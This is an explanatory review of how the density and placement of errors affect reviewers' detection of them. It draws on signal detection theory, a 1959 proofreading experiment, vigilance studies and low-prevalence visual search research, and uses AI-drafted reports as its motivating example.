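# How the density and placement of errors in long outputs affect whether reviewers detect them

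## Error density, placement and the measures of detection

Proofreaders check page proofs, programmers check each other's code, referees check manuscripts, and a growing number of people check text drafted by AI. No reviewer finds every error. How well a reviewer detects errors depends on skill, time and the kind of error, and it may also depend on how dense the errors are and where they occur. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1950s, mostly with short texts and images. It has become a practical problem again because people now review AI drafts, which tend to be long and mostly right.

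Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page financial report containing 400 figures, two of which are wrong. One error is on page 3 and the other is on page 31. A reviewer spends an afternoon on the report, corrects only the error on page 3 and signs it off. Would the reviewer have caught both errors if they had both been on page 3? Would the reviewer have caught a larger share of the errors if there had been forty?

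Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos from the official filings of 30 companies over 12 quarters. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and ran an automated check of each claim against the filings. The check marked between 1.17% and 1.77% of each agent's claims as contradicted by the filings. People rechecked 200 of these claims and agreed with the label in 188 cases. One memo, on the retailer Home Depot, gives comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the company's earnings release puts it at 0.8%. The same memo gives net sales for the quarter as $39.7 billion but sales of building materials alone as $52.8 billion, evidently a full-year figure. An attentive reader can catch the building-materials error from the memo alone, since a part cannot exceed the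 whole, but catching the missing growth figure requires opening the earnings release.

### Number, density, prevalence and placement

The imaginary report has two errors. Its *error density*, the number of errors per unit of material, is 5 per 1,000 figures, or one per twenty pages. Even counting errors requires a decision, because the Home Depot memo's "not disclosed" could count as one mistake or three. An experimenter who counts three gets three times the density and gives the reviewer three chances to notice the same thing.

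*Prevalence* is the share of separate items that contain an error or, in medicine, a disease. In North American breast screening, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four women in every 1,000 have a cancer, a prevalence of 0.3–0.4%. If a reviewer checks claims one at a time, each claim is an item, so prevalence equals the density of errors per claim. If a reviewer receives whole documents, prevalence is the share of documents with at least one error, and it can move in the opposite direction from density.

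In the investment memos, Codex, OpenAI's agent, had the highest rate of refuted claims (1.77%) but the lowest share of memos containing one (36.94%). For the other three agents, 1.17–1.28% of claims were refuted, and 40.28–41.11% of memos contained a refuted claim. Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Its faulty memos held 3.02 refuted claims on average, against 1.41 to 1.57 for the others, and 25 of its 360 memos held six or more.

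If each of *n* claims in a document independently has probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For DeepSeek's memos, with about 48 claims each, the formula gives 43%, close to the observed 40%. For Codex's memos, with about 63 claims each, it gives 68%, nearly twice the observed rate. Luo and colleagues do not use the formula as a prediction because errors may cluster.

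Published error rates are measured per claim or per response, and one cannot be substituted for the other. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows both. For the model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures were nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%.

*Placement* is where an error sits, including whether it comes early or late, which section or file it is in, and how close it is to other errors. Documents with the same error density can differ in placement, since ten errors can fall on one page or be spread over ten. An error's position in the argument, as distinct from its position on the page, often determines how much damage it does. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), a story from New Zealand's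 public broadcaster, describes a NZ$435,000 consultants' report which found that the city council had 330 staff too many. After publication, it was discovered that the consultants had counted current employees and vacant roles twice, and council papers listed further mistakes, including staffing costs overstated by $21.5 million. The council papers gave a more accurate surplus of 284, before correcting for other doubtful assumptions. (The mayor claims that AI wrote much of the report. Deloitte stands by its conclusions.) The errors were in the inputs, several steps before the headline number that most readers would have looked at.

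### Recall, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

*Recall* is the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports, and the *miss rate* is one minus recall. A reviewer who reports one of two errors has a recall of 50%. A *false alarm* is correct material that the reviewer reports as an error.

Recall alone is a poor measure of how good a reviewer is, because a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging every sentence. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the reviewer that caught 71 may be better at detecting errors or may just flag more sentences.

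Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. It treats each claim as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong claims give more on average than right ones, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written *c*, is how much evidence the reviewer demands before reporting an error, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A reviewer with a criterion of zero leans neither way, and a positive criterion means reluctance to report. If H is the hit rate (another name for recall), F the false-alarm rate, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

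*d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(H) + *z*(F)].

A reviewer with *d′* = 2 and *c* = 0 catches 84% of the errors and wrongly reports 16% of the correct claims. If *c* rises to 1, the same reviewer catches 50% of the errors and wrongly reports 2% of the correct claims. Recall drops by 34 percentage points because the reviewer has become less willing to report errors, although their ability to distinguish errors from correct claims has not changed.

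In a long document, these percentages mean very different workloads at different error densities. The table gives expected counts for the same reviewer and 400 claims.

| Criterion | Caught, of 2 errors | False alarms, of 398 correct claims | Caught, of 100 errors | False alarms, of 300 correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 1.7 | 63 | 84 | 48 |
| *c* = 1 | 1.0 | 9 | 50 | 7 |

With only two errors present, the neutral reviewer raises 63 false alarms and catches fewer than two real errors. A reviewer who counts misses and false alarms as equally bad makes the fewest mistakes by setting *c* to the natural logarithm of the odds against an error, divided by *d′*. At 5 errors per 1,000 claims, the odds are 199 to 1, which gives a criterion of about 2.65 and a recall of 5%. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion falls to 0.34 and recall rises to 74%.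 A reviewer who misses most of the errors in a nearly clean document may therefore be weighing misses against false alarms differently from whoever commissioned the review, rather than being careless.

The two measures also help in interpreting real results. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts how far they agreed with the outputs of an AI judge of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors so that the right answer was known. If a low agreement score counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct outputs. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7. Much of the shortfall in detection came from the experts' reluctance to reject outputs. With the same *d′* and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors, but they would also have rejected 29% of the correct outputs.

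The theory assumes that the reviewer looks at every claim, which is a problem for applying it to long documents. A reviewer with *d′* = 2 and *c* = 0 who skips half the pages will show a recall of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, which the formulas convert to a *d′* of 1.2 and a *c* of 0.8. Skipping therefore looks like a poorer ability to spot errors combined with greater caution in flagging them, even though the reviewer had neither. The experimenter cannot distinguish skipping from these traits without knowing what the reviewer read.

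### Documents that pass as clean

Part of the relation between error density and detection follows from probability alone. Suppose a reviewer catches each error with probability 0.8, whatever else the document contains. Recall per error is then 80% at any density, but the chance that a document passes as clean, meaning that the reviewer reports none of its errors, falls from 20% with one error to about 0.03% (0.2<sup>5</sup>) with five.

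"Sparse errors escape" can therefore mean two things. The first is that a reviewer is less likely to catch any given error when errors are few, which is a claim about recall and has to be tested. The second is that a document with few errors is more likely to pass review with none of them reported, which is true of any imperfect reviewer whose recall stays the same. A finding about sparse errors is hard to use unless it is clear which of these the researchers measured.

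Which measure matters depends on what happens after the review. If one reported error sends the whole document back for a full recheck, the chance of passing as clean matters, and the five-error document will almost certainly be sent back. If the author corrects only the errors the reviewer listed, the five-error document is worse off. It keeps one error on average, against 0.2 for the one-error document, and has a 67% chance of keeping at least one. The recheck rule can produce odd results. In the investment memos, Codex made the most errors per claim, but fewer of its memos had exactly one refuted claim, so a reviewer with a recall of 0.8 would pass fewer of its faulty memos as clean than of any other agent's.

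The 0.03% figure depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch or miss each error independently. Suppose half of all reviewers catch every error and the other half catch 60%. Average recall is still 80%, and a one-error document still passes 20% of the time, but a five-error document now passes about 0.5% of the time, roughly sixteen times as often as under independence. Real reviewers differ in recall, and each reviewer's recall also changes by the end of a long day. A document with many errors is therefore still much less likely to pass than a document with one, but the difference is smaller than the simple calculation suggests.

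### Three rival expectations

What is left to find out is whether recall per error itself changes with density, and there are reasons to expect each possible answer.

When errors are rare, reviewers may become less ready to report them or put less effort into looking. The best-known evidence for a change in readiness is the low-prevalence effect in image search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found that rarity makes people's criterion stricter without reliably changing their sensitivity. Effort can fall because a full check may take more time than it is expected to save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI model financial drafts to review and told it what share of them were defective. Looking up one line of the original statement counted as 3 minutes, and letting an error through counted as 10 hours.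 Nine lookups, or 27 minutes, were enough to catch every defect, so a full check was worthwhile only when more than 4.5% of drafts were defective (27 minutes out of 600). The model did check more as the stated rate rose, though not in the pattern that the paper's theory predicted. With a single lookup it caught 32% of the defects, and with three it caught 48%. The study tested one model with invented time values, so it is not direct evidence about people, but anyone whose time is valuable has the same incentive to check less when defects are rare.

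A high density of errors may instead lower the share that reviewers detect. Writing up each error takes time that could have gone into finding the next one, and a referee who has already found enough to reject a manuscript has little reason to keep reading closely. A reviewer who stops after five findings can still catch both errors in a document with two, but recall cannot exceed 10% in a document with fifty. The missed errors would mostly be those late in the document, so the effect of density would be hard to separate from that of placement.

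Density may also make no difference once the type of error and the reviewers' effort are held equal. Recall per error would then be the same at any density, and only the chance of a whole document passing as clean would vary. Type is hard to hold equal, because detection differs between kinds of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. In Litvak's test, all the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which was an omission, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

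Outside the laboratory, error type and density probably go together, since a careful author removes the obvious mistakes and leaves a few subtle ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones. In a sloppy document with eight obvious errors and two subtle ones, expected recall is 82%. In a careful document with two subtle errors, it is 50%. Comparing the two would suggest that sparse errors are harder to find, even though this reviewer's detection rates don't depend on density. To isolate the effect of density, an experimenter has to plant the same kinds of error in the same text and vary only their number, as a 1959 proofreading experiment did.

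## Proofreading one text with six different numbers of errors

In *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, a master's thesis in psychology at the University of New Mexico, Ahr (1959) had 216 undergraduates proofread the same 15 pages of typescript. Ahr took the text from André Siegfried's book *Canada* because it used familiar words and was unexciting. A typist prepared six versions, with 6, 9, 15, 30, 60 or 120 typing errors in every five pages, and 36 students read each version.

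Each version had equal numbers of three kinds of error: an omitted letter ("yor" for "your"), two swapped letters, and one wrong letter ("wark" for "work"). Ahr used random numbers to choose the line, word and letter for each error. The students put an X on every error they found and could not go over the text again. Density stayed constant for the first ten pages. For the last five, Ahr moved a third of each group to 6 errors, a third to 30 and a third to 120.

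Even the version with the fewest errors, 1.2 per page, had 24 times as many errors per page as the imaginary financial report with two errors in forty pages. The table gives recall on the first ten pages. The split by kind of error is calculated from the counts of misses in Ahr's appendix.

| Errors per five pages | Recall, pages 1–5 | Recall, pages 6–10 | Recall, both | Omitted and swapped letters | Wrong letters | False alarms, whole group |
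|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 69% | 73% | 71% | 75% | 62% | 181 |
| 9 | 66% | 80% | 73% | 70% | 81% | 133 |
| 15 | 87% | 70% | 78% | 73% | 89% | 124 |
| 30 | 84% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 92% | 229 |
| 60 | 86% | 85% | 85% | 81% | 93% | 174 |
| 120 | 81% | 77% | 79% | 75% | 88% | 188 |

Recall rose from 71% with six errors to 86% with thirty, then fell to 79% with 120. The differences between groups were statistically significant in both halves (F = 14.65 and 7.53, both p < 0.01). Ahr concluded that people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, up to a point.

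A change in the readers' criterion for marking an error is an unlikely explanation for the rise in recall from 71% to 86%. Assuming about 250 words per page, a change in criterion large enough to do this would have multiplied false alarms by four or five, but the 30-error group had only about a quarter more than the six-error group. Caruso and colleagues, by contrast, did find a shift in criterion in image search.

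Skimming fits the results somewhat better, since it reduces hits and false alarms in the same proportion. Skipping a fifth of the words would roughly account for the gap between the six-error and 30-error groups. But the groups with 9 and 15 errors had far fewer false alarms than skimming would produce.

### A few hard words

The experiment's main weakness is that its results depend on the particular errors it used. All 36 readers in a group saw the same typescript, so adding readers would make the figure for that typescript more precise but wouldn't make its errors more typical. With six errors in five pages, each error accounts for a sixth of a reader's score, so one obscure error that everybody misses lowers the group's recall by 17 percentage points.

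Something like this seems to have happened. Across all versions, readers caught 88% of wrong letters, compared with 80% of swapped letters and 74% of omitted ones. But on the first five pages of the six-error version, they caught only half of the wrong letters. Those pages had just two, and one of them appears on the thesis's sample page, which has "Sir Welfrid Laurier" instead of "Sir Wilfrid Laurier". Laurier was prime minister of Canada until 1911, and few undergraduates in New Mexico probably knew how to spell his name.

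When wrong letters are excluded, the sparsest and densest versions no longer differ, with readers catching 75% of omitted and swapped letters at both six and 120 errors per five pages. The groups with 30 and 60 errors still did better than the rest. That difference remains to be explained, but it isn't simply that sparse errors are harder to catch.

In the 15-error group, recall fell from 87% on the first five pages to 70% on the next five, although the readers and the error density were the same. On the first five pages, 17 of the 36 readers missed exactly one error, which was always a pair of swapped letters. On the next five, 22 readers missed exactly two of the five swapped pairs. The appendix does not identify the words, but most of these readers probably missed the same ones. The group's misses of omitted letters also rose from 15 to 64. Across all six groups, recall of omitted letters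 barely changed (76% to 74%), so general tiredness is an unlikely cause.

In the group with nine errors, the figure rose instead, from 66% to 80%. These changes of 17 and 14 points at constant density are about as large as the 15-point gap between the groups with six and thirty errors.

Ahr noticed that scores varied much more between readers in some groups than in others, with the largest variance about five times the smallest, but this is fairly harmless because the groups were the same size. A more serious problem is that the significance tests treat the readers as a sample but the errors as fixed. Suppose the chance of detection varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average detection rate for a random draw of twelve errors, the number in ten pages of the sparsest version, then has a standard error of about six points, however many people read them.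 Some of the rise from 71% to 86% may be real, but we can't tell how much from Ahr's design.

### Changing the density for the last five pages

On the last five pages, readers caught 75% of the errors at the six-error level, 74% at the 30-error level and 80% at the 120-error level. The 30-error level had the highest detection rate on the first ten pages but the lowest on the last five. Neither the new density (F = 2.71, *p* ≈ 0.07) nor the density readers had met earlier (F = 2.17, *p* ≈ 0.06) had a statistically significant effect.

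The comparison by earlier density is the cleaner of the two. Readers presumably worked on the same last pages with the same errors, whichever version they had read before, so a few hard words could not favour one group over another. Readers of versions with 30 or more errors caught 79%, while readers of sparser versions caught 74%. This fits the idea that finding errors makes people more alert to the next one. However, the difference is only a third of the gap between six and thirty errors on the first ten pages, and the split at 30 is drawn from the results themselves. Repeating this part of the design with many more errors and many more readers could settle the matter.

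### Expectation and saturation

Ahr attributed the rise in recall to expectation. A proofreader who finds few errors comes to expect few, so they are less ready to see one and miss a larger share. The idea came from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for signals that seldom appear. The psychologist James Deese and his colleague Ormond had people watch a simulated radar screen for three hours. Observers detected 46% of targets when there were 10 an hour, 64% at 20, 83% at 30 and 88% at 40.

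Deese had two hypotheses about results like these. According to the *expectancy* hypothesis, observers keep something like a running average of the gaps between past signals, which sets their alertness. According to the *reinforcement* hypothesis, each signal restores an observer's alertness, which then fades until the next one. Both predict better detection when signals are frequent, but they differ on placement. Reinforcement implies that a signal soon after another is easier to catch, so ten errors on one page would be found more often than ten errors spread over ten pages. Under expectancy, the latest gap matters only as part of the average.

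Norman Mackworth's data count against reinforcement. In his Clock Test, devised in the 1940s for research on radar operators, people watched a pointer move in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They detected 74.1% of the signals that came 45 to 60 seconds after the previous one, 75.9% after 1.5 to 3 minutes, and 79.6% after 5 to 10 minutes. Mackworth suggested that lapses in perception are more frequent just after a person has responded to a signal.

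Ahr used this to explain why recall dropped at the highest density. When errors follow one another quickly, each detection interferes with the next, an effect Ahr called saturation. This explanation extrapolates far beyond Mackworth's data, in which the shortest gap was 45 seconds. Readers of the 120-error version met an error roughly every ten words, or every few seconds. Ahr also suggested that readers of the dense versions took longer and grew tired. Detection by Mackworth's observers had dropped from 84% in the first half-hour to 74% in the second, but Ahr did not time the students.

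In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev compares the clock task to proofreading: finding a spelling mistake in one sentence is easy, but reviewing a long text is harder. The comparison is limited because a double step of the clock's pointer is gone in a moment, while a typing error stays on the page and the reader sets the pace. When Donald Broadbent used signals that stayed until somebody noticed them, people did not become slower on average during the session, although their response times became more variable.

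A dial-checking study that Ahr cites, by Weldon and colleagues at the Sandia Corporation, is closer to checking a document. People checked whether dials were set correctly. They found 81% of the wrong settings when 1.7% of settings were wrong, 97% when 17.8% were wrong, and 95% when 21.4% were wrong. A separate test of skill with dials ruled out the possibility that the groups with more errors had abler people. This is fairly good evidence that the error rate affects detection when people check items one by one, but a dial has no surrounding sentence to distract the checker.

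### Evidence since 1959

No later experiment appears to have varied the number of errors in running text as Ahr did. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) note that changing the length of their passage would change its error density, but they leave this to future research. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022), a literature review from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, covers line spacing, fonts and properties of words, but not error density. In *The impact of font on typo detection*, Heffernan, Wolfe and Kosovicheva (2025) built a task in which people search paragraph-like displays for typos. The task would suit a test of how typo prevalence affects detection, but they kept typos on half of the trials throughout.

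The best later evidence comes from Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that corrects scanned books in successive rounds. According to *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, an analysis of the project's own records, a typical volunteer finds a larger share of the errors on pages that have more of them. The project also had first-round volunteers go over the same books repeatedly, up to ten times, and fitted a curve to 80 such rounds. On that curve, a round that changes 10% of the words is followed by one that changes only about 1%, while a round that changes 0.1% is followed by one that still changes 0.07%.

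The project's analysts offer two explanations. Volunteers who find nothing may get bored and stop paying attention, in which case it would make sense to plant errors to keep them alert. Or early rounds, like a careful author, may remove the easy errors and leave the hard ones. The records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The records also overstate how much volunteers miss in clean text, because not every change is a correction. Volunteers kept altering hyphens and ellipses that others had already settled, and in the tenth round of one book they found no scanning errors but still made changes.

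The pattern may not be universal either. In *Confidence in Page Tests*, a Distributed Proofreaders discussion of eleven projects, one volunteer found the detection rates strikingly similar from round to round, although each round should leave fewer errors for the next.

### Errors that readers miss at any density

The kind of error can matter more than the number. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* describes an experiment with errors that occurred naturally in two everyday texts. About 210 people read roughly 1,500 words containing about 100 errors, a density close to that of Ahr's most crowded version. They found 54% of the errors, while Ahr's readers found 79%. They caught 71% of the errors in sentence structure but only 33% of the spelling errors, though this ranking is uncertain because the errors were in different positions in the texts.

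Most research finds that spelling errors are easier to detect than other errors. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* sums up earlier experiments in which people caught errors within a single word more reliably than errors of grammar or meaning, which require the reader to combine several words. For example, a reader can spot "wark" on its own but needs the rest of the sentence to see that "cone" should be "come". Background noise impaired detection of grammar and meaning errors but not of errors within a word. Mouthaan and Vitello list confusions between words that sound alike, such as "to" and "too", among the harder errors to detect. Most of the errors in Ahr's experiment produced misspelled words, so recall there was probably higher than reviewers would achieve with false statements in correctly spelled sentences.

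Readers are also poor at noticing missing and repeated words, a failure Huang and Staub (2021) review in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* In the eye-movement experiment reported in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, people noticed a repeated "the" on only 46% of trials, even though the experimenters asked them after reading whether there was an error.

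Readers check predictable words less closely than surprising ones. Harris and Perfetti gave students a 14-page passage about Al Gore with 40 misspellings, ten doubled words and ten missing words. Each misspelled word appeared in a predictable context for some readers and an unpredictable one for others. For example, 87% of readers caught "systim" after "solar", and 91% caught it after "cosmos". Across all the misspellings, readers caught about 80% in predictable contexts and 86% in unpredictable ones. Predictability reduced detection most when the wrong letter was in an unstressed syllable, and readers caught 77% of those misspellings in predictable words.

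Readers' understanding of their task made a larger difference. Harris and Perfetti told one group that finding errors was the priority. They told another that the study was about comprehension, and a note at the bottom of the instructions asked readers to circle any errors they noticed. The first group found 84% of misspellings and the second found 71%. The rates were 54% and 31% for doubled words, and 57% and 34% for missing words. The true gap is probably wider, because the comprehension group's figures exclude the 14 of its 63 readers who circled nothing. A reviewer who reads a report mainly to learn what it says is reading much as the comprehension group did.

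The findings on familiar text conflict. Betty Ann Levy found in experiments published in 1983 and 1984 that people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had read it before. But in 2012 Pilotti and Chodorow found that people caught fewer errors the more familiar the text was. They suggested that the results differed because Levy's readers had whole essays both times, whereas their own readers studied whole essays but proofread separate sentences. How people become familiar with a text may matter too. In earlier experiments by Pilotti and colleagues, typing out a passage helped people notice misspellings in it later, but writing their own essay from its contents did not.

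There is little experimental evidence that people are generally worse at proofreading their own writing than other people's. Eye-tracking comparisons of the two have found at most a weak difference, too small to be statistically reliable. Writers often say that they cannot see their own mistakes, and they may be right about particular ones, such as a false belief that they held while writing and still hold while checking.

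## Searching images for rare targets

Few researchers have varied the number of errors in a text, but many have varied how often a target appears in a series of images. They were mainly interested in airport security and cancer screening, where few images contain a target. In most of their experiments, a person decides whether each image contains a target before moving on to the next one. The experimenter changes only the prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a target.

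Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, with jumbled, overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. False alarms fell as misses rose.

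Testing professionals is harder, because a thousand images at 1% prevalence contain only ten targets and a radiologist may read only a few thousand cases a year. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, got around this by adding 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's regular screening work over many months, with the radiologists' consent. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that this was more than twice the miss rate when radiologists read the same 100 scans as a set. Because the scans were the same, a few hard ones cannot explain the difference, as a few hard words might in Ahr's proofreading experiment. But clinical work differs from a test session in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

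### Giving up sooner and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, use two thresholds to explain why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The criterion is how much evidence a person needs to decide that an item is a target. The *quitting threshold* is how long the person searches before answering "no". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner, so they can miss a gun in a suitcase either by looking at it and dismissing it or by never looking at it.

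Wolfe and Van Wert tested a simpler explanation, that people who answer "no" hundreds of times become quick and careless with that answer. They put a target in 98% of the images, so "yes" was usually the right answer. If repetition alone made people hasty, their "yes" answers should have become faster. People made more false alarms, but their "yes" answers did not speed up.

Eye-tracking research supports both thresholds. People look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of work on baggage screening. When people look straight at a target, they are also more likely to dismiss it if targets are rare, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) note in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

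The clearest evidence that people dismiss targets they have located comes from experiments that changed what people were asked to do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of answering yes or no. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and the item people picked was often the target. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, asking people to decide whether the item they had picked really was a target, and the effect came back.

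The quitting threshold, or how long someone searches before deciding that no target is there, also matters. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a T among 24 similar letters. At 10% prevalence, students who spent longer before answering "no" tended to be more accurate (r = 0.79, with accuracy measured as hits minus false alarms). But making people take longer has not worked well. Researchers have tried delaying when people can answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at, and neither removed the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

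### Misses that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), objected that many of the misses might be mistaken keypresses. Someone who has pressed "no" fifty times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

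The table gives their results. Sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*) are calculated from the average miss and false-alarm rates of the group that could not correct its answers.

| Images with a tool | Misses, no correction | False alarms, no correction | *d′* | *c* | Misses, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
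| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

When people could correct themselves, they missed 10% of the rarest tools instead of 31%. Some of the people who could not correct themselves evidently noticed their mistakes too, because they slowed down after missing a rare tool even though nobody told them they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect misses when people can correct their answers, but their evidence is too weak to support this. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer, and although the rise was not statistically significant, a group of only ten people could easily fail to show a real effect.

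Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later gave people the same chance to correct their answers in a harder task with simulated baggage, but people still often missed some types of rare target. Peltier and Becker list this study, along with an earlier experiment of their own, among the failures to replicate the original result. Hasty key presses probably explain many misses in quick, simple searches, but they matter much less when the target is hard to recognise.

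The group without corrections also illustrates a criterion shift. Its sensitivity was almost the same at all three prevalences, while its criterion rose from 0.6 to 1.4. Skipping parts of the images would not produce this pattern. If skipping alone had caused the extra misses at 2% prevalence, the group would have made about 53 false alarms, but it made about six.

The shift was also reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally bad. With a *d′* of 3.7, people should then raise their criterion by about 1.0 when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, and this group raised it by 0.8. However, Fleck and Mitroff had told people to treat the tools as dangerous items in airport luggage, which should have made them much more willing to risk a false alarm.

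### How large the shift is

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, published in July 2026, covers 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%). On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 large. The average effect on sensitivity was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so it could easily be zero. The criterion shifted more when the gap between the two prevalences was wider, and the shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals.

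The average shift of −1.80 is probably too large to rely on in practice. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier explanation, and they doubt that unpublished results would overturn the finding. They are probably right about the direction of the shift, but its average size could still be inflated. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified for the analysis had usable data.

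Feedback is a second reason for caution. In many experiments, people learn after every image whether their answer was right, and this feedback was associated with a criterion shift 0.97 standard deviations larger. People who screen luggage or review reports seldom get such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity cards, points out that screeners would not be needed if someone already knew the right answer to each case.

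### When rarity makes people report more

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018), people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Levari and colleagues named this widening of a category when its examples become rarer *prevalence-induced concept change*.

Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback matters because it shows people that nearly all their "no" answers are right, so they learn that targets are rare and become more confident in saying no. Without feedback, people see only a long run of their own "no" answers, which may make them suspect that they are missing something.

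*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared people searching with and without feedback for a T among Ls, at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who got none did not reliably miss more, but they made more false alarms. Targets at 20% prevalence are not very rare, though, and a letter T is a much clearer target than most errors in a report.

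Experiments with medical images had more moderate results. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. With feedback, they became stricter when targets were rare. Without feedback, this shift disappeared and may have reversed slightly. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes a similar test with cancerous blood cells. Experts and novices both became stricter with feedback, and neither group shifted reliably without it. Removing feedback therefore often removes the low-prevalence effect, but clear widening of the target category is best established for categories with unclear boundaries, such as blue and purple.

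Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found the usual rise in misses. But they told people before every 200 images whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. Radiologists know from experience that cancer is rare in screening. The rise in misses may depend more on what people believe about prevalence than on how they came to believe it.

This could help explain why Ahr's proofreaders did not make many more false alarms in the versions with more errors. They marked up a typescript without learning whether they were right, so they had little evidence of how common the errors were. Concept change may also be one reason Distributed Proofreaders volunteers kept altering a book after they had stopped finding scanning errors in it. People who are supposed to find mistakes but can't may start to treat matters of taste as mistakes.

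### Mind wandering

Dewis and colleagues proposed that people miss rare targets partly because long runs of empty images are boring. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of the people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. Nobody got feedback on their answers.

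People missed more targets when their minds were wandering, and in displays with a target, the low-prevalence group reported more wandering. Dewis and colleagues then compared statistical models of the misses. The best model included an effect of mind wandering but not of prevalence, and the data supported it about eight to ten times more strongly than models that included both. A second method of comparison showed little difference between these models.

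That result is hard to take at face value. Participants in this experiment missed rare targets more often, which would not happen if prevalence affected neither accuracy nor mind wandering. In the most detailed model, prevalence also had a clear effect of its own. Dewis and colleagues settled on the more cautious interpretation that rarity makes minds wander, wandering causes misses, and rarity also has some direct effect.

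They also found that people whose minds were wandering took slightly longer to answer "no" and made more false alarms. When targets were rare, people instead answered "no" faster and made fewer false alarms. So although mind wandering can add to the misses, it can't produce the shorter searches and stricter criterion for reporting a target that usually come with rare targets.

The evidence on mind wandering is also correlational. People who realise they have just missed a T may report that they were distracted, although withholding feedback made this less likely. Answering a question after every fourth display probably kept people more alert, so the experiment may understate how much minds wander in a long, dull search.

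### Extremely rare targets

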